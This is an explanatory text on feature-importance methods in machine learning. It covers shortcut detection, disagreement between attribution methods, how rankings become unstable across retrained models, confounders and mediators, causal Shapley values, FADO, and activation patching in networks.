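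Data from a new hospital may not be enough for the third step, because the shortcut may work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that the position of the patient's body differed between X-rays with and without COVID-19 in both of their collections, so some of the performance their networks kept on the new X-rays may also have come from shortcuts. It is safer to build a test set in which the suspected feature is equally common in every class, or present in every image, as in the truck experiment.

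Another way to test for shortcuts is to remove the part of the input that ought to matter and check whether the model still works. This requires neither an attribution map nor a guess about the shortcut. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that certain COVID-19 classifiers performed no worse when the lungs in chest X-rays were covered. It also describes a classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent segments of a widely used collection of speech recordings, presumably because recording conditions differed between patients and healthy speakers. Such results show that a classifier can answer correctly without the expected signs of disease, and attributions can then suggest where to look for the information it used.

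## Why importance rankings change between methods and between retrained models

Two analysts who study the same data can rank the features differently for three reasons. They may have used methods that measure different things, their scores may contain random error, or they may have trained different models that predict equally well. More computation on the same model reduces only the random error.

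### Different methods applied to the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought scores from different methods could not be compared, but most expected the methods to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

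The researchers turned these expectations into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two lists have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both lists. The lists "income, age, debt" and "income, debt, savings" have a feature agreement of 2/3 and a rank agreement of 1/3.

They then compared six methods. One model was a neural network that predicts COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, from seven features. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. But this measure is very strict, because if one method puts an extra word first and moves the others down a place, rank agreement is 0 even though ten of the eleven words are the same.

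Some of the disagreement follows from the formulas. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. For example, the model 2x₁ + x₂ has gradient (2, 1) at the input (1, 3), so the plain gradient ranks x₁ first. Gradient × input and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero both give (2, 3), so they rank x₂ first. Both rankings are correct, because a one-unit change in x₁ has the larger effect, while x₂ contributes more to this prediction. The two rankings of bike rental features also conflicted largely because they measured different things. Ewald and colleagues point out that no score can measure more than one type of association at once.

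Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and gradient × input in 7.0%. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its output matched intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours explanations that make a flawed model look sensible. Of the 14 participants who had seen such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

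*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between methods as something developers can control when they train a model. Reducing it could spare users some confusion, but agreement between two methods does not show that either one measures what the user wants to know.

### Random error in the scores

Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so random error probably explains little of the disagreement they found. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared this error with the effect of retraining. They used a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs, and called a pair unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time.

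They first kept one neural network fixed and ran Kernel SHAP 20 times, each time filling in missing features from a different random sample of rows. The share of unstable pairs was 11% with 50 rows per sample and 4% with 200. They then trained 20 networks that differed in their random starting parameters, and 87% of the pairs were unstable. Extra sampling would have done little to prevent most of these flips, because the networks relied on the features to different degrees.

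### How equally accurate models come to rely on different features

In the two-feature example, the best model is 2x₁ + x₂. Suppose training moves an amount a of the first coefficient to the second, which gives (2 − a)x₁ + (1 + a)x₂. The expected squared error rises by

2(1 − ρ)a²

where ρ is the correlation. With a = 1, the model becomes x₁ + 2x₂. If the noise has variance 1 and the features are independent, this change lowers R² from 0.83 to 0.50, so nobody would confuse the two models. At a correlation of 0.9, R² falls only from 0.90 to 0.875. But the permutation importance of the two features changes from 8 and 2 to 2.2 and 7.6, which reverses the ranking. Rows in which the features differ greatly are rare at this correlation, so the data contain little evidence about how to divide the weight between them.

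Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the models of a given type whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. They call these models a Rashomon set, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. For each model, they divide the loss after shuffling a feature by the loss before, so a value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. The range from the lowest to the highest value in the set, called model class reliance, shows variation that you cannot see from a single model's value. In the example above, the value for X₁ is 9 for the best model and 2.8 for the one with swapped coefficients.

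They applied the method to COMPAS, whose formula is secret, by training models to predict the scores of 3,373 defendants in Florida. The tolerance was about 10% of the loss. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Every good model of this type therefore relied more on the second group. The 95% intervals for the two ranges overlap slightly, so the evidence is a little weaker once sampling error is included. The result applies to COMPAS itself only if some model in the set relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Prior offences may be partly a proxy for race.

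### Why no ranking can satisfy three requirements at once

Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that people might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature the higher score.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is free of ties if it puts every pair of features in order. The paper's word for this is "complete", but it is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.

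Suppose income has a higher importance score than debt in one model, but a lower score after the model is retrained. A ranking without ties must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, meaning that it stays the same after retraining, income must come first for the retrained model too. But a ranking that is faithful to the retrained model's scores must put debt first. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and free of ties in this case.

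The proof is short mainly because it assumes that models with opposite rankings exist. Correlation enters the proof only through that assumption. The result would apply even to a perfect importance score, unlike the theorem on complete and linear methods, which concerns what scores reveal about one model.

The assumption is best supported when two features are interchangeable in the data, meaning that swapping their columns would not change the joint distribution. If a model relies more on one of them, swapping its two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the other. A training procedure that treats both features alike is equally likely to produce either model, so either feature is equally likely to rank higher.

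Real features are rarely interchangeable, and a clear difference in importance can keep their order stable even when they are highly correlated. In the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their flip rate among boosted trees was 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its flip rate was 2%. In data from the lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

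It is less clear how large the difference between the coefficients needs to be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, one of the paper's simulations had a flip rate of 48% and another had no flips.

Caraker and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The proof of the ranking impossibility uses none of the axioms about how models behave, only the assumption that models with opposite rankings exist. Lean also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms. The paper's numerical predictions depend on whether real models satisfy the axioms, which Lean cannot check.

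### How strongly a boosted model favours one feature

If the first tree in a boosted model splits on X₁, it also removes much of the error that a correlated X₂ could have explained. Later trees train on the remaining errors, so splitting on X₂ improves their fit less. The random seed can affect which feature is split on first, for example by determining which rows are used to train each tree.

Caraker and colleagues assume that the favoured feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) of the splits in a model with T trees, and that the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of the two scores is

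1/(1 − ρ²)

This is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. At correlations of 0.9 and above, the paper's own measurements are much lower:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

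One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, it captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. Multiplying ρ² by this fraction lowers the predicted ratio at ρ = 0.9 to 2.1, close to the measured value for trees with one split. For deeper trees, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. The formula therefore predicts the size of the imbalance poorly, although even a small imbalance can reverse a ranking.

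In a random forest, by contrast, the trees train independently, so no feature gains a lasting advantage and the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows. For the LASSO, the paper gives an infinite ratio because it assumes that the penalty keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, though in practice the LASSO can keep several.

Fixing the seed only hides the problem. The boosting software gives identical models for every seed if each tree uses all the rows and columns. With these settings, rankings still flipped when the researchers trained each model on a different 80% of the data.

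### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, three or more of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

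The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would miss about two thirds of the pairs whose true rate of disagreement is exactly 10%. But stable pairs can also be counted as unstable. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of this. If 20 such pairs were independent, the chance of counting at least one as unstable would be 79%. Datasets with many features have many pairs, which probably explains part of the jump from 35% to 93%. The survey shows that some instability is common, but not that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

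Unstable rankings can matter a great deal when people act on the top feature alone. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, researchers trained 25 models and compared the main reason for refusal under each. For 43% of the refused applicants, that reason depended on which model the lender used.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, gives up the requirement that a ranking be free of ties:

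1. Train at least 25 models with different seeds.
2. Calculate each feature's global SHAP score in every model and average the scores over the models.
3. For each pair of features, divide the average difference between their scores by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √M, where M is the number of models.
4. Report a tie if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96.

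In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. Closely matched features need more models. The flip rate for worst perimeter and worst area was still 29.8% with 25 models. The paper reports 0% with 50, but the test used only 50 models in total, so there was apparently only one average and nothing to compare it with. Reducing this pair's flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models, according to the paper's formula. A tie therefore means that the order is unclear from the models trained so far, though training more might settle it.

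Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show in *Partial Order in Chaos* that averaging attributions across models without allowing ties can suggest a difference between features that does not exist. They trained five neural networks on simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ had identical roles. At one input, the average attributions were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁. Four of the networks ranked x₂ higher, but the one that ranked x₁ higher had the second-best accuracy.

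They instead keep only the statements on which every good model agrees. In this example, x₁ and x₂ both rank above x₃, which ranks above x₄, but the models disagree on the order of x₁ and x₂. This gives more information than a separate range for each feature, because two ranges can overlap even if every model ranks the features the same way. Tolerating more extra loss admits more models, which leaves fewer points of agreement. Laberge and colleagues provide ways to check the whole set for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks.

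Averages and partial orders suit a scientist who wants to learn about the data, since the choice of seed has no scientific meaning. However, they do not describe the one model that a lender or hospital has deployed. If that model relies heavily on an applicant's bonus and hardly at all on salary, reporting the two as tied misrepresents how it reached its decision. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own scores alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

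An organisation can avoid this conflict by deploying the average of the models' predictions. Laberge and colleagues note that, for linear methods such as SHAP, the average of the models' signed attributions exactly equals the averaged model's attribution. In their example, the averaged model was also more accurate than any of the five networks. The equality does not hold for DASH's global scores, because DASH takes absolute values before averaging over the models.

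## Why an important feature need not be a cause of the outcome

A feature can rank first under every method and in every retrained model and still have no effect on the outcome. Importance scores are computed from a model and its data, and systems in which the features have very different effects can produce the same data.

### Four causal stories behind the same data

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. An intervention on a variable removes the arrows into it and leaves the others in place. In the barometer example, air pressure has one arrow to the needle and another to the weather, and pushing the needle by hand removes only the first. Entering a different needle position into a forecasting model would change the forecast, but that intervenes on the model's input, not on the barometer.

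Suppose that the features in the two-feature example have a correlation of 0.9 and the noise has variance 1. All three variables are jointly normal, so their means, variances and correlations describe the data completely. At least four causal stories fit these data perfectly:

| Causal story | Change in Y if X₁ rises by 1 | Change in Y if X₂ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ influences X₂, and both influence Y | 2.9 | 1 |
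| X₂ influences X₁, and both influence Y | 2 | 2.8 |
| A hidden cause influences X₁ and X₂, and both influence Y | 2 | 1 |
| Y influences X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 0 |

If X₁ influences X₂, raising X₁ by one unit adds 2 to Y directly. It also raises X₂ by 0.9, which adds another 0.9. If X₂ influences X₁ instead, raising X₂ adds 1 directly and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 through X₁. With a hidden cause, changing one feature leaves the other alone, so only the direct effects remain. In the last story, the features are like two symptoms of a disease, and relieving a symptom does not cure the disease. (This story also needs a weak shared influence on the features, because Y alone would give them a correlation of only about 0.85.)

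The best model is 2x₁ + x₂ in all four stories, so the importance scores are also the same. For X₁ and X₂ respectively, permutation importance is 8 and 2, LOCO is 0.76 and 0.19, and the marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are 2 and 1. All three methods rank X₁ first, although X₂ has the larger effect in one story and neither feature has any effect in another. More rows or a better model would not help, because a method that uses only the data and the model must give the same answer in all four stories, and that answer can be right in at most one of them.

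Outside knowledge can rule out some of these causal explanations. If both features were measured before the outcome Y occurred, Y cannot have influenced them. But a hidden variable could still influence both the features and Y, in which case both features could again have no effect on Y.

### Confounders, mediators and effects of the outcome

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, simulated several small causal systems 50 times each, with different strengths of influence. They measured a feature's effect as the change in the average outcome, in standard deviations, when the feature moves from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. They then trained boosted trees on the data and calculated SHAP scores. The scores and effects are on different scales, so the useful comparison is between rows.

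| Causal structure | Feature | True effect | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 0.52 |
| Z → X₁ and Z → Y | X₁ | 0 | 0.07 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| Y → X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 0.52 |
| X₁ → C and Y → C | C | 0 | 0.53 |

In the second row, Z is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome. X₁ scores close to zero because the data include Z and the model can use it directly. A hidden confounder is more likely to mislead. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream sales and drownings. A model with no data on the weather will predict more drownings when sales are higher, and sales will get a high score.

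Confounding can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. According to *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026), doctors are more likely to prescribe targeted cancer drugs to patients with advanced disease, who already have worse prospects. A model without data on tumour stage could therefore link a helpful drug to shorter survival.

In the third structure, X₁ affects the outcome through X₂, a mediator, as the dose of a drug acts through its concentration in the blood. X₁ has a large effect but scores only 0.08, nearly the same as the confounded feature, which has no effect.

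Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, found the same problem in a larger simulation with 10,000 rows and eight features. One feature, X, influenced the outcome only through a mediator and had a correlation of 0.92 with it. When all eight features were included, X had a coefficient near zero in a linear regression and hardly any importance in a random forest. Another feature, H, was half the outcome plus a little noise. H had almost all the importance in the forest, whether importance was measured from the splits or with Shapley values. When Vowels removed H and the mediator, X became important in the linear regression and in a neural network, but a different feature, which the mediator influences, was more important in the forest. In real data, an analyst would need to know the causal graph to decide which features to remove.

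H is an effect of the outcome, like X₁ in the fifth row of the table. X₁ scores 0.52 there, the same as the direct cause in the first row. Such features are easy to include by accident. For example, an insulin prescription predicts diabetes very well, but only because doctors prescribe insulin after the diagnosis.

### Colliders and suppressors

C in the last row is a collider, a variable with arrows from two others. It also predicts Y without influencing it. Knowing a collider's value makes its causes informative about each other, as knowing the outcome did for the two coins.

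Suppose a model has to predict the weight of a parcel from x₁, the total weight of the parcel and its crate, and x₂, the weight of the crate alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂. If people choose crates without regard to what goes inside, the crate's weight is unrelated to the outcome, but the model still needs it to subtract from the total. A feature with this role is called a suppressor. The networks trained on the balanced watermark in the cat-and-dog study may have used the watermark's pixels in this way.

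*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that many popular attribution methods consistently give importance to suppressors. For linear models, gradients and LRP give scores that reduce to the model's coefficients, which is −1 for the crate's weight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) counts such scores as errors because it requires an important feature to be associated with the outcome. But the score is correct under the conditional definition of importance, because the crate's weight adds information once the total is known. The score is misleading only if someone concludes from it that heavier crates make parcels lighter.

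The sign of a score doesn't show whether the feature affects the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that a negative score can belong to a suppressor or to a feature that really does lower the outcome, and that telling them apart requires causal knowledge.

### A model of customer renewals

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show how several of these structures can mislead a company at once. They simulated 10,000 customers who either renew a software subscription or let it lapse, and trained boosted trees on eight features to predict renewal. The discount, advertising spending and number of bugs reported had the highest global SHAP scores. Customers who reported more bugs had higher predicted chances of renewing, while those with larger discounts had lower ones.

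| Feature | Relation in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None (encountering a bug lowers renewal) |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive |

The data do not include how much each customer needs the product. Customers with a strong need use the product more, report more of its bugs and usually renew. Sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested. Product need is therefore a hidden confounder for both bug reports and discounts. The model would still be useful to a finance department that only wants to forecast revenue, because bug reports do predict renewals.

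The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product often or have recently had an upgrade, and both of these raise renewals. The data include both confounders, but the training procedure favours simple models, so the model uses advertising as a summary of them. Mistaking advertising for a cause of renewals would be harder to notice than the mistake about bugs, since it seems plausible that advertising helps.

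When the data include all the confounders, methods designed for causal questions can correct for them. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which works in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the errors of the spending model predict the errors of the renewal model.

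If advertising works, customers who received more of it than expected should renew more often than expected. The test found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). But for discounts, the same method wrongly estimated a large negative effect because it could not adjust for product need.

Sales calls raise renewals partly by leading to further customer interactions, which are also in the data. The model attributed most of this effect to the interactions and underestimated the effect of the calls. Removing the interactions from the model corrected the error. An analyst has to keep confounders in the model and leave out mediators, such as the interactions, but correlations alone do not show which is which. When it is unclear whether a feature is a confounder or a mediator, Dillon and colleagues consider it safer to keep it, since that tends to hide real effects rather than create false ones.

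### How business research interprets the scores

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business papers and found 150 that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. Judging from the wording, they concluded that 42% treated the scores as facts about the data and another 15% were ambiguous. Some papers inferred whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, and others ranked the features by their influence on it. One advised hotel managers to plan their services around the scores. Leading journals published 73% of the 150 papers and 76% of those that clearly misread the scores, so the problem was about as common there as elsewhere.

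These papers failed to meet a standard weaker than causation. Ragodos and colleagues asked only whether scores match the marginal effects, which describe how the outcome varies with each feature in the data. They simulated 5,000 loan applications, with approval based on a linear formula, and trained a neural network that was right 86% of the time. Being married slightly helps under the formula, but one approved married applicant had a negative SHAP score for marriage. Credit score had the largest coefficient in the formula but was not among his top three features.

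Some of this mismatch is expected, because a SHAP score depends on how far the applicant's value is from the average. Dividing the scores by that distance brought them closer to the true effects, as did averaging over several accurate models, but neither removed the mismatch. The wrong sign for marriage must have another source, such as the network learning a small effect incorrectly.

Sarpong and Commey list similar misreadings from applied papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They conclude that no standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

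### Adding a causal graph to the attributions

Some methods let the analyst supply those assumptions. *Causal Shapley Values* keeps Shapley's formula but changes the payoff of a coalition to the average prediction after an intervention on its features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

In the two-feature example at (1, 1), suppose that X₁ influences X₂. Setting x₁ to 1 raises the average of X₂ to 0.9, so the payoff is 2.9. Setting x₂ to 1 does not change X₁, so the payoff is 1. Setting both gives a payoff of 3. Therefore x₁ adds 2.9 if it is set first and 2 if it is set second, an average of 2.45. The average for x₂ is 0.55.

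Asymmetric Shapley values use the conditional payoff but average only over orders in which causes join before their effects.

| Causal story | True effects on Y | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ influences X₂ | 2.9 and 1 | 2.45 and 0.55 | 2.9 and 0.1 |
| X₂ influences X₁ | 2 and 2.8 | 1.1 and 1.9 | 0.2 and 2.8 |
| Hidden cause of both features | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1.55 and 1.45 |
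| Y influences both features | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 1.55 and 1.45 |

The analyst has to know which row applies before calculating the values. Even then, the values often differ from the effects. Completeness requires the values to add up to 3, whereas the effects in the first row add up to 3.9 because X₁ acts partly through X₂. In the last row, neither feature affects Y, but both get credit because these methods explain the prediction, not the outcome. When Flaxman and colleagues calculated causal Shapley values using the true causal system, the values had a correlation of only 0.59 with the true effects in linear systems. Do-Shapley, a related method that divides up the outcome's response to interventions, reached 0.95.

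*Causal Shapley Values* lets the analyst put groups of features in causal order instead of specifying a complete causal graph. The analyst also states whether the features within each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. In the paper's bike rental example, the order is the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the predicted rentals were similar. Marginal Shapley values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also credit the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December.

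Asymmetric values are more sensitive to mistakes in the assumed order. In the example with two fair coins, each coin scores 1/4 when the prediction is 1. If the analyst assumes that the first coin comes before the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, although neither coin influences the other.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from the data instead, using the PC algorithm, which looks for pairs of variables that are independent or become independent once others are known. In one test, the method correctly gave mental health a score of zero for body mass index and credited diet and sleep. But in the two-feature example, no two variables are independent, whether or not the third is known, so PC could not determine the direction of any arrow.

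Calculating causal Shapley values becomes too slow with thousands of features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts integrated gradients to use a causal graph. The method trains a separate model to predict each feature from its causes in the graph. As the input moves from the baseline to its final value, the method splits each feature's movement into a part that follows from its causes and a remainder, and credits the first part to the causes. In the two-feature example, if X₁ influences X₂, 0.9 of the one-unit rise in x₂ follows from x₁. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ therefore scores 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 and x₂ scores 0.1.

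In simulations with known effects on the model's output, this method almost perfectly ranked the features that have no causes of their own, and it took minutes rather than the hours needed for causal Shapley values. Michiels and colleagues also applied it to a network that detects whether blood cells have been exposed to interferon, a protein involved in immune defence. The method ranked the genes that regulate the response much higher than ordinary integrated gradients did. Ordinary integrated gradients were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most, which are often further downstream.

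The graph for the interferon data came from a database of published biology and was only approximate. In tests with damaged graphs, missing or reversed arrows made the results worse, while extra arrows did little harm. Hidden confounders distorted the size of the scores. The method also assigns importance to features the model ignores if they influence features it uses, which makes the method unsuitable for debugging.

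### FADO: learning effects from simulated systems

Flaxman and colleagues' method, FADO, needs neither a causal graph nor a trained model to explain. It is a neural network with 14.2 million parameters that takes a table of data and estimates the effect of every feature on the outcome. Each training example is a simulated causal system, for which the researchers can calculate the true effects:

τⱼ = (E[Y | do(Xⱼ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xⱼ = −1)]) / σ_Y

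Each feature is measured in standard deviations from its mean, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. FADO was trained on about 1.2 million systems from 11 families, including linear and curved relations, mixtures of numbers and categories, and systems with hidden confounders. The main version handles tables with 3 to 15 features.

The table shows the correlation between estimated and true effects in 500 new five-feature systems of each type. LiNGAM, an older method, infers a causal graph assuming linear relations, noise that is not normally distributed and no hidden confounders.

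| Method | Linear, normal noise | Linear, other noise | Curved (polynomial) | Linear with a hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Simple correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

SHAP and permutation importance did worse than simple correlation, probably in part because they assign little importance to causes that act through a mediator. FADO did well in most systems, but these came from the same simulators as its training data. With hidden confounders, do-Shapley was more accurate than FADO, though it had the advantage of access to the true system.

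FADO identifies causes more reliably than it estimates the size of their effects. In the small systems with confounders, colliders and effects of the outcome, its estimates for features with no effect were all within 0.01 of zero. But it estimated the effect of the direct cause at 0.66, about half the true value of 1.33.

FADO's results on real data are mixed. Across 124 randomized trials, its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. Another network, which is told which column is the treatment, reached 0.96. In a marketing experiment, a shop had e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was the outcome plus noise. FADO estimated the effect of this column at 1.03, although it has none, and the effect of the e-mail at −0.01, although the experiment had shown 0.22. SHAP also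 ranked the added column first. In a laboratory device with coloured lamps, FADO estimated an effect of 0.92 for a passive light sensor, more than for any of the lamps, though its uncertainty estimates flagged the sensor as doubtful.

Training cannot remove the ambiguity among the four causal stories. When several systems fit a table equally well, FADO can at best average their effects, weighted by how common each system was in its training simulations. If the four stories were equally common, the ideal answer for the two-feature example would be about 1.7 for X₁ and 1.2 for X₂ before rescaling, which matches none of the four.

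Flaxman and colleagues prove a limit for an even simpler case. Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. If X influences Y, its effect on FADO's scale is 1.2, and if Y influences X, the effect is 0. An estimate of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.36 either way, and no method that uses only such data can guarantee a smaller error.

Noise that is not normally distributed can reveal which variable influences the other. If X influences Y linearly with such noise, the errors from predicting Y from X are independent of X, but the errors from predicting X from Y are not independent of Y. With normal noise, the errors are independent of the predictor in both cases and do not show the direction, which is why LiNGAM falls from 1.00 to 0.39 in the table. FADO's better result with normal noise must come largely from assumptions built into its simulations, which may not hold for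 an analyst's own data.

### Choosing what to test

An ordinary importance score can be good evidence of a cause when the feature is unrelated to the other features and to any hidden confounder. The economy met this condition in the customer data, so the model captured its effect well. Such independence is rare in nature, but an experimenter can create it by assigning a feature's values at random.

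Cheng and colleagues prove a more general result for the average change in a model's prediction when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. This change is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

- the data include every relevant variable;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome;
- the model has learned the true probabilities;
- no influences happen to cancel out.

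The analyst does not need to know how the features influence one another. But the result does not cover causes that act only through other features, and hidden variables can produce false positives. For example, if product need is hidden, bug reports would wrongly count as a cause because they stand in for it.

Importance scores are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for identifying causes. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using scores to propose hypotheses and other methods to test those hypotheses. Michiels and colleagues intend their scores to help biologists choose genes for experiments. A false lead wastes one experiment, which may be acceptable if the alternative is to test thousands of genes.

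A shortlist can also miss real causes, since a feature may score low only because a mediator is in the data. Vowels suggests checking how strongly each feature is related to the outcome on its own, which would have revealed the feature with a correlation of 0.92. It also helps to remove features recorded after the outcome and to ask people who know the field about possible confounders.

In the customer example, the three features with the highest scores would have made a mixed shortlist for trials. Trials of extra advertising would have shown no effect, and no company would add bugs to its product as a test. A trial of discounts would have shown a small benefit, although the model suggested harm. Offering discounts at random would remove the arrow from product need to discount, so the company could estimate the effect by simply comparing renewal rates.

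## Why importance does not show how the model computes its answer

An analyst can run an experiment on a model by raising an applicant's income from 30,000 to 40,000, leaving every other input unchanged and running the model again. Only the income differs between the two runs, so it must have caused any change in the output. No hidden confounder can explain the change, because the analyst set both values. Scores from such runs can therefore support causal claims about which inputs affect the output, but they do not show how the model computes the output from those inputs.

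### Two programs for exclusive-or

Here are two programs that compute exclusive-or, the rule from the coin example, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ:

- A lookup table stores the four possible inputs with their answers and returns the answer from the matching row.
- A logic circuit has three gates. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, a NAND gate outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, and an AND gate combines the two results.

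The two programs give the same output for every input, so any method that only runs a model and reads its outputs must give both the same importance scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement implementation invariance, and LRP does not always meet it. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that methods that only query the model meet it automatically. The requirement makes sense for a score that describes how the output responds to the inputs, but a score that meets it cannot distinguish the table from the circuit.

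The difference matters to someone who wants to repair or edit the program. A wrong entry in the table makes one answer wrong, but if the OR gate is stuck at 0, the circuit outputs 0 for every input, so two of the four answers are wrong.

An analyst can always make a full record of a network's internal steps by writing down every number it computes for a given input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input, but it is usually too long to give much insight. Researchers who study mechanisms want a compact description that uses concepts the network has learned.

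### Scoring the parts of a network

The search for such descriptions often begins with importance scores for a network's internal components. In a language model, these can be neurons, each of which outputs a single number, or attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the methods closely resemble those for inputs:

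| Technique | For input features | For internal components |
|---|---|---|
| Change one part and measure the output | Covering a patch of an image | Activation patching |
| Average a part's contribution over coalitions | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |
| Multiply a difference by a gradient | Gradient × input | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear formula to many removals | LIME | COAR |

Activation patching compares two prompts that lead to different answers:

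1. Run the model on the first prompt and record the output of every component.
2. Run it on the second prompt.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with its value from the first run.
4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the first one.

The logic circuit is small enough to try this on by hand. On input (1, 0), the OR and NAND gates both output 1, and so does the circuit. On input (1, 1), the OR gate still outputs 1, but the NAND gate outputs 0, so the circuit outputs 0. Copying the OR gate's value from the first run into the second changes nothing. Copying the NAND gate's value changes the circuit's output to 1, so the NAND gate accounts for the difference between the two inputs. The lookup table has no such gate to overwrite, so experiments on components can distinguish programs that input scores cannot.

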